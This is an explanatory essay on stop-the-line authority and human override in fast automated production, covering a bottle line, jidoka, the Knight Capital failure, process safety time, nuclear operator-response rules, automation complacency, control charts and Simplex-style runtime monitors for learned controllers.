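# Stop-the-line authority and human override in automated production that runs faster than people can review

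## What does it mean to stop the line, and who or what may do it?

Stopping the line means ending or suspending production because something has gone wrong or may have. The phrase comes from factories with a moving conveyor, but the practice is much the same in a robot cell or a chemical plant. In each, work halts until someone has dealt with the problem. Stop authority is the recognised right and the practical means to halt production without asking permission. A worker who is allowed to stop the conveyor but has no switch within reach lacks this authority, as does one who can reach the switch but expects a reprimand for using it.

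Automation makes stop-the-line authority harder to assign because machines accept parts, move arms and change temperatures faster than people can review the results. The stop therefore often has to be automatic. Manufacturers then have to decide which people and machines may stop the line, restart it or keep it running despite a warning.

### A bottle line

A plant that refills glass bottles might run washed empties past a set of cameras at 600 a minute, which leaves a tenth of a second for each. That is 36,000 an hour, which is not especially fast, since MVTec's *Bottle Inspection with High Speed* describes a machine that checks up to 100,000. Krones, a German maker of bottling machinery, sells a machine that inspects the side walls, base, screw thread and sealing surface of each empty container, checks for leftover liquid or caustic from the wash, and pushes the faulty ones off the belt.

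Each acceptance or rejection is an automated decision, a choice that a production system makes and carries out without a person approving it first. Rejecting a bottle doesn't stop the line, because the other bottles continue to the filler. The stop depends on verification, which means checking an automated decision or its result against a stated limit, rule or measurement. On this line, a sensor behind the pusher could confirm that each rejected bottle has left the belt. The plant could also send through a test bottle with a known defect to see whether the inspector rejects it. Or it could set a limit of, say, ten rejections in a row, because a dirty lens or a failing washer is a more likely cause than ten separately damaged bottles. When one of these checks fails, the line halts because the inspector's other decisions are also in doubt.

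Inspection machines can miss bad bottles and reject good ones. Krones claims that its machine wrongly rejects only 0.3 percent of containers, which would be about 108 good bottles an hour on this line. This is a sales figure, given without test conditions. Krones' *Evolutionary quantum leap in inspection technology* attributes many false rejects to water droplets or foam left from washing, which older machines cannot reliably tell from dirt or damage and so reject as a precaution.

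The checks that stop the whole line can fail in the same two ways. A false stop, which process engineers call a spurious trip, halts production when nothing is wrong. A missed fault is a faulty decision that verification passes, and the harm depends on how long the fault continues. The useful measure is exposure, the number of faulty decisions the system carries out between the start of a fault and the stop. If a camera froze on the image of a good bottle and the system accepted every bottle after it, exposure would grow by 600 a minute, assuming each acceptance without an inspection counts as a faulty decision.

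### The loom and jidoka

Some power looms could stop themselves by the 1840s. In a power loom, a shuttle carries one thread, the weft, back and forth across the lengthwise threads. Lancashire looms of that decade stopped when the shuttle ran out of thread, and one weaver could mind four or more of them. In Japan, Sakichi Toyoda, whose family business grew into the Toyota group, fitted his own power loom with a device that stopped it when the weft broke or ran out. Toyota dates the device to 1896, while *The Birth of Jidoka*, a chapter of the company's history, dates the loom's completion to 1897.

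A loom that keeps running after its weft thread breaks feeds warp into cloth that has no weft, producing damaged fabric at full speed. The 1905 model also stopped when a warp thread broke. The automatic stop protected quality and, according to the model's instruction manual, also meant that nobody had to watch the machine constantly and one operator could run several.

Toyota later made this a general principle called jidoka, which it translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". The machine stops when it detects an abnormality, or the operator stops the line. *Applying the Jidoka concept to white-collar departments* (Manabe, Heller and Marinov, 2026) defines jidoka as a sequence: stop work when an abnormality occurs, determine the cause, take countermeasures, and resume. A simple cut-out switch provides the stop but not the search for the cause. Retying a broken thread restarts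 the loom, but the thread may break again an hour later. The 1905 loom also had a controller that kept the warp at constant tension, and the threads broke less often.

Some writers think "stop and fix" is too narrow a description of jidoka. Baudin (2015), in *Jidoka isn't just about "stop and fix"*, calls it a complete approach to automation and notes that Toyoda's Type-G loom of 1924 also changed its own shuttles, which reduced the need for people in normal running. In Toyota's own account, which partly supports him, engineers are supposed to do the work well by hand and learn what an abnormality looks like before they build detection into a machine. On the bottle line, someone would have to learn what a bad bottle looks like before setting up a camera to detect one.

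Lean Enterprise Institute's *Automatic Line Stop* contrasts jidoka with the opposite policy of mass producers, who keep lines running to get full use of their equipment, even when known defects recur, and repair the products at the end. This policy can make sense where stops are expensive and repairs are cheap. It works badly where a defect becomes invisible or irreparable later in production, such as a chip of glass in a bottle that is then filled and capped.

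### Who holds the authority

The loom is the simplest case of a machine that can stop itself. It stops without anyone's approval, but only for faults its designer anticipated, so a loom with a thread sensor will keep weaving the wrong pattern.

Workers notice things that no sensor was installed to detect, such as a smell or an odd noise. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* draws on a 1931 book about Ford's River Rouge works in Michigan. According to the book, any worker there was free to halt the conveyor with a switch or an overhead cord, and management expected it. The cord also lit a numbered lamp in a control room, where an operator logged the stoppage and sent a mechanic if it lasted more than two minutes. Toyota's better-known cord calls a team leader first, and the line halts only if the problem persists.

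Supervisors and control room staff are a third group who may hold the authority to stop the line. They can see several parts of a plant at once and may recognise that a stop in one place will cause trouble in another, but they see the process through instruments, so faulty instruments mislead them too. In many workplaces they also decide when work may start again. US rules for offshore oil and gas separate the power to stop from the power to restart. The text on FindLaw requires operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work when there is imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". OSHAcademy, a safety-training provider, explains that work may resume only when the one person on the facility with "Ultimate Work Authority" determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. This asymmetry is sensible because an unnecessary stop usually just delays work, whereas a premature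 restart can put people back in front of the hazard.

The last holder is a separate protective system. Process plants call theirs a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only task is to bring the plant to its safe state, in which the hazard in question is absent or controlled. A stop that such a system starts automatically is called a trip. The system is separate because the ordinary controller may be what has failed. If one computer both sets the pressure in a vessel and judges whether the pressure is too high, a single bad reading can make it do both wrong. Designers also try to make protective systems fail-safe, so that a fault, or a loss of power or signal, leads to the safe state.

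### Production stops and safety stops

The bottle-line stops described so far are all production stops, which protect the goods. Safety stops prevent injury or damage. The two can look the same from a few metres away because the machinery is still in both cases, and people have died after mistaking one for the other.

On June 18, 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016), Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered a robotic station with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cited the company, and an independent review commission upheld the citations in 2023. Manufacturing Dive reports that the penalty was $1.3 million and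 that, although supervisors were present, Ajin had not followed the required lockout procedure, in which workers power down equipment before such a task.

A production stop commonly leaves a robot's motors energised and its program waiting mid-cycle so that work can resume quickly once the fault clears. This is dangerous for anyone inside the fence, because nothing holds the robot at rest. A safety stop must bring the equipment to its safe state and keep it there until someone deliberately resets it. Entering a machine to work on it generally also requires lockout, which means cutting the power and locking the switch. An emergency stop is for danger that has already appeared. A single human action starts it, and it takes priority over the machine's other functions, but like a safety stop, it is no substitute for lockout.

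Safety stops also cannot replace production stops. A switch that cuts the power when someone opens the inspector's door cannot detect a cracked bottle. Stopping everything is not always safe, either. A chemical reaction that produces its own heat may need its cooling pump to keep running after everything else has stopped, so a quality check that shut down the whole plant could turn a bad batch into a hazard.

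### Overriding in two directions

An override is a person's action that replaces the system's decision. The term covers both stopping the system and keeping it running. A bottle-line operator who hears glass breaking in the filler may press the stop button even though every check has passed. An operator may also restart a system that has stopped, or keep it running when it is about to stop. For example, if the line halts after its inspector rejects ten bottles in a row, the operator may see foam on the glass, reset the counter and restart the line.

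The second kind of override is sometimes right. If the foam really was the cause, the stop was false and the operator has corrected it. But the operator's evidence is usually weaker than it seems. Seeing foam on the ten bottles in view doesn't rule out a failing washer, which would also leave caustic in bottles that look fine. Running a faulty line is also generally worse than stopping a healthy one, because a needless stop loses some output, while the override removes the protection just as it has responded to a fault. The difference is smaller in plants where shutting down and starting up are themselves hazardous, so a needless stop is a more serious concern there than in a bottling hall.

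Unlike a single override, a bypass disables a protective function, temporarily or permanently, so the function will not respond to the next fault either. Resetting the counter once is an override, but raising its limit from ten to ten thousand is in effect a bypass, even if the on-screen menu uses a different label.

### Approval, veto or notice

A person's ability to override a machine depends on when the machine involves them. The machine may wait for a person to approve its proposal, announce the action and allow a limited time for a veto, or act and inform the person afterwards. The standard reference for these distinctions is a scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up for underwater robots in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The condensed version that later authors reprint has ten levels. At level one the human does everything, and at level ten the computer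 decides everything and ignores the human. Approval, veto and notice afterwards are levels five, six and seven. At level eight the computer informs the human only if asked, and at level nine only if it decides to.

Applied to the bottle line, the scale gives no single answer. Nobody can approve or veto a bottle in a tenth of a second, so the individual rejections sit at level seven or eight. The automatic halt after ten rejects is at level seven too: the line stops, and a lamp tells the operator. Restarting might be at level five, with the machine ready and a person giving the word. A change to the camera's sensitivity could reasonably wait for approval as well, since it happens once a week and affects every bottle after it. (Strictly, a choice that waits for approval is not an automated decision in the sense defined above.)

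Sheridan and Verplank probably would not have minded this mixed result. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) complain that later researchers applied the scale to whole systems, though it originally described decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that he and Verplank proposed the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for designers.

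Johnson and colleagues doubt that the scale's levels form a true order, because a computer that only offers a list of options can hold a good deal of power if the person has no other way of knowing what was left off it. They also point out that in the original wording of level six, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", yet the functions listed for the human don't include stopping it. They read this as an oversight in a model that treats work as a series of turns, when a person with a veto has to watch while the machine acts. The omission was in the table more than in the engineering of the day, since an experimental manipulator at Sheridan's own laboratory had a stop button that froze all movement until the operator signalled it to continue.

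The two wordings of level six also differ in how long the human has to intervene, which matters for fast production. The human has "plenty of time" in the 1978 text but only "a restricted time to veto" in the condensed version. As that time shrinks towards zero, the person is merely notified afterwards, even if the manual still calls this a veto. The person is then left watching a process that nearly always runs correctly. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators in such jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

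## When is a person too slow to be the safeguard?

An operator with very little to do can still catch a fault if there is time. To estimate the time needed, the interval between the start of a fault and standstill can be split into five parts. First, a sensor or a check detects the fault. The operator then has to notice the signal, work out what it means and act, which may involve crossing a room to reach a button. Finally, the machine runs down, because a moving belt doesn't halt as soon as somebody cuts the power. An automatic stop needs only the time for detection and run-down, plus a moment for its logic.

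The number of faulty decisions that get through follows from a short formula:

exposure = decision rate × total time to stop

The bottle line makes ten decisions a second, one per bottle. Suppose that detecting a problem and braking the line each take a tenth of a second, and that the operator needs 19.8 seconds in between to respond. In those 20 seconds, 200 bottles pass. An automatic stop with the same sensor and brake takes 0.2 seconds and lets two through. Even if training halved the operator's response time, about 100 bottles would still pass.

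These times are illustrative and assume a very good brake. A loaded conveyor might need two seconds to stop. If it slows evenly, about ten bottles go past in that time, whether a person or a sensor started the stop. (The formula overstates this number because it assumes the conveyor runs at full speed until it stops.) Faster electronics would then gain almost nothing, and the plant would do better to buy a stronger brake.

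Slow detection can matter more than everything else. If the camera freezes and the only way to find out is a test bottle sent through every half hour, up to 18,000 bottles may pass before an alarm sounds. Whether the operator then takes twenty seconds or two to respond makes little difference.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented example of this exposure comes from stock trading, where every faulty decision leaves a record. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost control of its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

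A technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The function had relied on a counter to track when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the server kept sending orders to the market after customers had received all their shares.

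The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, an average of roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight had time to prevent this. At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and the error, and it had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

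When trading began, senior staff noticed large positions building up in a holding account. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits it was supposed to help them enforce, and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians seem to have spent much of the 45 minutes looking for the cause, and the router stayed connected while they did. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction like the eighth.

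Staff could have disconnected the router without first diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting it and had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, the staff who saw the positions at the opening might have ended the episode within minutes.

An automatic limit would have been much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the holding account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm added an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second that morning, so a working limit could have tripped almost at once. It might also have produced false stops on ordinary days, since the account held positions from several sources. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

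### Process safety time

Exposure is a good measure when each further decision adds to the damage. But an overheating vessel may do no harm for ten minutes and then burst, so the measure there is whether the stop comes before the burst.

Engineers call the time from the start of a fault to the harmful event, if nothing intervenes, the process safety time. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) quotes the definition in the main standard for safety instrumented systems, with a note that this time is a property of the process only. Better training or a quicker valve therefore shortens the response but doesn't lengthen the process safety time. A person counts as a safeguard only if the whole response, from detection until the plant is out of danger, fits inside that time with a margin. The margin has to cover more than average conditions. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*,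 a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, adds that a protective system should be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, show how to estimate the time for a distillation column and the equipment around it. They divide the distance between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the speed at which the process moves:

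time available = (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

One of their cases concerns a gas compressor whose outlet normally runs at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C, and the equipment's limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose steadily by 4 degrees a minute (a rate made up for this example), the operator would have 10 minutes from alarm to limit. The temperature would reach the limit 14.5 minutes after the fault began, but nobody would know about the fault until the alarm sounded 4.5 minutes in.

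Akintoye and Harrow call the shorter interval the process safety time, although the definition they quote measures it from the failure. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee responsible for IEC 61511 complained that people often use the term wrongly and said the committee was drafting a separate term, "maximum equipment response time". The shorter interval is the safer choice for judging an operator.

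Real processes do not move at a steady rate, so Akintoye and Harrow also simulated the plant in three scenarios. They cut off the refrigerant to a condenser upstream of the compressor in one, shut the column's vapour outlet in another, and let the liquid at the column's base drain away in the third. In all three, the time between alarm and danger was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide recommends as the minimum for answering a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm could not count as a protective layer in any of them.

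Even an operator with enough time to respond may not be an adequate safeguard. According to slides by HSE (2016), Britain's workplace safety regulator, an operator is not an independent layer of protection if he relies on the ordinary control system's sensor or has other demands on his time. A failed sensor would give the controller and the operator the same false reading, however long the operator had to think.

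### The 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators have set a fixed allowance for the time people need to respond. *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors* (2020), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA), requires safety functions to work without operator action for 30 minutes after the event that starts an accident. A plant that depends on earlier action must justify it, with written procedures that staff regularly practise in a full simulator.

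Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses about the same figure in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), but counts from when control room staff learn that a safety system is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which ONR quotes, suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

The half hour is a design principle, and ONR says plainly that it is not a measured response time. It rests on the assumption that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. It is meant to make designers provide enough automatic protection that nobody has to act in that period.

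In a made-up case, an alarm sounds one minute into an accident, the crew needs 12 minutes to understand it, and starting an extra cooling pump takes another four. The crew would probably finish at minute 17. Under the British rule, however, the safety analysis can't assume that anyone starts work on the pump before minute 31, which puts completion at minute 35. The plant may leave the job to the crew if the pump has to start by minute 40, but if the deadline is minute 25, the plant should be designed to start it automatically, even though the crew would probably be quick enough.

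ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks, and gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is already controlling the load, can recognise the few faults that are possible, and always responds by stopping the crane. Knight's technicians could have had a similarly simple task if the firm had told them to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. A reactor crew usually has to diagnose the fault before it can choose a response, and the allowance is mostly for that diagnosis.

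The American Nuclear Society (ANS) set out a more detailed method for deciding whether an operator could take a given action or an automatic system had to, in *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984). A later edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), gave separate time allowances for diagnosis and action. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014) report these allowances in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* as follows, where *n* is the number of separate manipulations the action involves.

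| Expected events per reactor per year | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| 0.000001 to 0.01 | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

Unlike the 30-minute rule, these figures are based on measurements, made in reactor simulators. They are taken at the 95 percent level, so they allow for slow crews as well as typical ones. Rarer events get more time, presumably because crews have less practice recognising them.

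Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean engineering company KEPCO E&C, think a flat 30 minutes is too conservative for the more common events. Korean safety analyses assume no operator action for the first 30 minutes after a break in a pipe that draws coolant from the reactor. The US regulator allowed credit for operator action after ten minutes at the American plant on which the Korean design is modelled. The longer assumption makes the calculated consequences worse, which reduces the safety margin on paper. A plant designer has an interest in recovering that margin, but the simulator data give the argument some support.

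The 1994 figures may no longer apply, because ANS replaced that edition with *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times. ANS reaffirmed the new edition in October 2024, according to its *LLWRCC Org Chart*.

The US regulator, the NRC, also considered writing its own time criterion. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff took up the question in 1978 and closed it in 2000 with no new requirement, concluding that better training and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. In a 1982 analysis, they had assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The staff acknowledged very large uncertainties in the result, but their assumptions reflect the same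 belief as the 30-minute rule, that people do better once the first few minutes have passed.

A fixed time allowance seems the better choice while a plant is still being designed, because nobody can test the crew yet and the designer may be tempted to assume a fast one. Once there is a simulator, measured response times are better evidence, provided the crews in the test did not know what was coming.

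### Human speed as a constant

Machine designers use fixed human speeds too, though for a person whom the machine might injure. A light curtain is a row of beams in front of a hazard, and breaking a beam stops the machine. It has to stand far enough away that the machine comes to rest before a hand gets there. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the standard's 2024 edition:

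S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the minimum distance in millimetres, and K is a person's approach speed, set at 2,000 millimetres a second for a reaching arm or 1,600 for walking. T is the overall response time, including the time the machine takes to stop. DDS allows for how far someone can reach past the device before it reacts, and Z is any further allowance.

If the curtain and machine together need 0.2 seconds to respond and stop, and the two allowances come to 50 millimetres, the curtain must stand at least 2,000 × 0.2 + 50 = 450 millimetres from the hazard. If brake wear adds 0.02 seconds, the distance grows to 490 millimetres. The designer can move the curtain or shorten the stopping time, but can't rely on workers to reach more slowly. The constants also have limits, since ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the previous edition, did not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the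 machine.

A person's arm moves at about the same speed on a quiet night shift as on a busy morning, but the time they take to notice a fault varies far more and tends to grow when the automation works well.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then ask a person to check that the automation is working. Citing earlier vigilance research, she noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

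Bainbridge's paper is an essay and reports no experiment, but later experiments largely support her argument. In one well-known laboratory design, participants steered a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed more of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. They were much better at catching failures when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

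Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation complacency in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not remove it, and that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The last finding is a problem for factories, which often automate inspection so that the operator can do something else.

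A meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance while everything worked, but people coped worse when it failed and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was clearest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. On the bottle line, this happens when the camera rejects a suspicious bottle instead of just highlighting it.

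These eighteen experiments suggest that a response time measured in a drill, when everyone expects an alarm, will be too short for an ordinary shift. They don't show how many seconds a factory should add for inattention, because eighteen is a small number and a participant with an hour on a simulator may respond differently from a process operator with ten years at the same plant.

### What people can still guard

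People are still useful as safeguards because they notice faults that no designer foresaw. At Knight, people watching a system that generated no alerts saw the positions building up.

Nuclear rules require a plant to be safe without operator action for the first 30 minutes, but they still allow operators to add protection during that time. ONR expects operators to be able to start a safety system before it starts automatically, or to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. WENRA similarly requires that a reactor's protection system not prevent operators from taking correct actions in an accident.

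Bottles go by too fast for a person to check each one, but a restart can wait for someone to approve it. Between those extremes, whether a person can be the safeguard depends on how quickly the faulty decisions add up. A person can't catch a frozen camera in time unless the plant can tolerate a few hundred bad bottles. If a washer gradually leaves more caustic in the bottles over several hours, a person can catch the problem as long as someone regularly looks at the trend.

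A plant can also give people more time by delaying steps it can't undo. If finished pallets stay in the warehouse for a day before delivery, an inspector has a day to find a fault that passed the camera in a tenth of a second. The delay doesn't reduce the number of bottles affected, and the plant may have to destroy thousands of them, but none will have reached a customer. A robot arm that is about to hit someone has to stop automatically because the plant can't delay the injury.

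## How does a system detect a failed decision, and how sensitive should the check be?

An automatic stop needs a test that can tell bad decisions from good ones without a person's help. The most reliable tests are simple and miss many faults. Subtler tests catch other faults, but it is harder to predict when they will work.

### Limits and interlocks

A fixed limit compares one number with a boundary. If the controller of a bottle washer sends a command for water at 95°C and the limit is 80°C, the system rejects the command or halts. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, it can keep a filling valve closed until a bottle is underneath. Engineers can test limits and interlocks thoroughly because there are few cases to try.

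Neither catches a wrong decision that stays inside the boundary. Water at 50°C may be too cool to clean the bottles, but it is below the upper limit of 80°C, so the check allows it. Adding a lower limit helps only if the right temperature is always about the same.

The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, discusses a robot that has to pick up a cup and wash it. The gripper can close without securing the cup, so a sensor that registers only the closing would count a missed grasp as a success. Completing the washing movements doesn't prove that the cup is clean either, so cleanliness has to be measured separately.

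### Physics and second sensors

A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible, or with another reading. A full tank of water can't cool from 80°C to 20°C in one second, so a thermometer that reports such a drop has probably failed. On the bottle line, a program could detect the frozen camera by comparing each image with the one before, because photographs of different bottles are practically never identical in every pixel. It would find the fault within a few bottles, instead of waiting up to half an hour for a test bottle.

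Such a check can miss slow drift, because a thermometer that drifts by a tenth of a degree a day never gives an impossible reading. A second thermometer would reveal the drift, but not which of the two is wrong. This is one reason some plants install three and take a majority vote of their readings.

Two sensors of the same type can also fail together, as when steam fogs both cameras. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), running copies of a learned program likewise gives little protection against a flaw in its design, while different algorithms or kinds of sensor share fewer failures. On the bottle line, a scale would check a camera's reading of the fill level better than a second camera would.

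### Control charts

Statistical process control detects faults from the pattern of many measurements, usually with a control chart. At regular intervals, someone measures a small sample and plots its average on the chart, which has an upper and a lower line. Engineers set these lines from the variation of the process when it is running well, not from what the customer will accept. According to Gershwin's MIT lecture notes, *Quality and Quantity* (2007), the lines are usually six standard deviations apart, so each is three standard deviations, or 3 sigma, from the average.

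Suppose a filler puts 500 millilitres into each bottle on average, with a standard deviation of 2 millilitres. Every ten minutes, the plant measures four bottles and plots their average. These averages have a standard deviation of 1 millilitre, half that of single bottles, so the 3-sigma lines are at 497 and 503 millilitres. If the volumes are normally distributed, about one sample in 370 will fall outside the lines even though nothing is wrong. The table shows the effect of moving the lines in to 2 sigma.

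| Position of the lines | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a shift of 1 ml | Average time to detect a shift of 3 ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 62 hours | 7.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 2 sigma | 3.7 hours | 1 hour | 12 minutes |

The narrower lines catch the small shift seven times sooner but raise false alarms about 17 times as often. Which setting is better depends on what a millilitre of overfilling costs. Neither would be adequate for a dangerous fault, because 12,000 bottles pass in 20 minutes. A chart based on samples also misses a single cracked bottle unless that bottle happens to be sampled.

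Control charts help a plant decide whether a stop would do any good. Some defects are random, so one bad part doesn't make the next any more or less likely to be bad. Others begin when something happens to the machine, such as a tool breaking, and continue until someone repairs it. Kim and Gershwin argue in *Quality and Quantity Modeling of a Production Line* that after a random defect, the plant should scrap or rework the part and keep the machine running, because a stop would reduce output without preventing any defects. They suggest that Toyota's practice of stopping at the first bad part rests on an implicit assumption that the fault will persist.

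### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A learned model, a program trained on examples, often gives a score with each answer. An inspection model might classify a bottle as good with a score of 0.97, and the plant could send every bottle scoring below 0.9 to a second inspection. This catches borderline cases, such as a faint line that could be a scratch or a seam.

The model's confidence score is weaker evidence than a second sensor because it comes from the model whose decision is in doubt. A model that has learned to treat a certain type of crack as a reflection may pass cracked bottles with a score of 0.99. The plant also has to compare the scores with actual results. About 97 percent of the bottles that score 0.97 should turn out to be good, but this may stop being true when the lighting changes or a new supplier's glass arrives.

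A model with only the categories "good" and "cracked" has to choose one of them even for a picture of a glove on the belt, and its score may be high. A separate test can measure how far each input lies from the training data and flag those too far away. It would probably catch the glove, a new bottle shape or a badly smeared lens. It misses errors on bottles that look ordinary, and it may flag harmless changes such as a new glass colour. It also depends on a good measure of distance, because a brighter lamp changes far more pixels than a hairline crack does.

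*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) proposes a related test for systems that combine several specialised models. In its example, when a car's dry-road model starts to predict wheel motion poorly, the system gives more weight to a slippery-road model. If it is still unclear which model applies, a monitor can request a switch to a simpler controller. The example is an illustration, not a test result, and the paper lists difficult cases that a proper experiment would have to include, such as friction that changes gradually and faults that look like a change of road.

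### Runtime assurance

Testing a learned controller before installation can't cover every situation it will meet. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends adding protection during operation, known as runtime assurance. A simple monitor that engineers can check thoroughly takes control from a more capable but less trusted controller when necessary.

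Many such systems are modeled on the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system runs the fast program without letting it add, delete or alter any item, then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it. The result is always correct, even if the fast program fails, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

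Checking a command to a machine is harder, since there may be no single correct command. Sha's solution checks whether the plant would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct.

Take a tank that overflows at 100 centimetres. A learned controller sets the inflow once a second and can raise the level by up to 2 centimetres a second. The fallback controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes five seconds. Each second, the system goes through these steps:

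1. The learned controller proposes an inflow.
2. The monitor predicts the level one second later if the valve follows the proposal.
3. The monitor adds the water that could still enter if the fallback then had to close the valve.
4. If the total is no more than 100 centimetres, the valve follows the proposal. Otherwise the fallback takes over and closes it.
5. The fallback stays in control until the tank has settled, and the learned controller then resumes.

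The switching condition follows from steps two and three:

highest level for a given inflow = 100 − inflow × (1 + 5)

At full inflow, the fallback has to take over once the level passes 88 centimetres. When the level rises at half a centimetre a second, filling can continue to 97 centimetres, so a fixed limit of 88 would cause a false stop.

The system has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover the plant. At 95 centimetres and full inflow, the tank has not overflowed, but closing the valve may no longer prevent an overflow. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not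 hit anything but which no brake can stop in time.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a case where the switch came early enough. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor repeatedly ordered him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case, the pilot was the capable but unverified controller, and the monitor didn't require any information about why he had stopped flying.

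This independence from the main controller is a practical advantage for learned models. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to reverify the safety mechanism each time the controller changes. They add that the mechanism doesn't justify installing a controller that nobody trusts.

A very cautious switching condition causes needless fallbacks, while a more exact one may need a lot of calculation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that calculate the condition in advance to save computing time, and others that check each proposed series of commands during operation and use a stored safe series if the check takes too long. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum wait before switching back, to make sure the fallback has stabilised the system.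 Without such a wait, the tank's two controllers might take over from each other every few seconds.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is much more complex than its secondary one. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

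### When monitor and controller share a sensor

If the tank has only one level sensor and it sticks at 50 centimetres, the learned controller will keep filling and the monitor will approve every command until the tank overflows. A separate float switch near the top would protect against this because it works on a different principle and is unlikely to stick at the same time.

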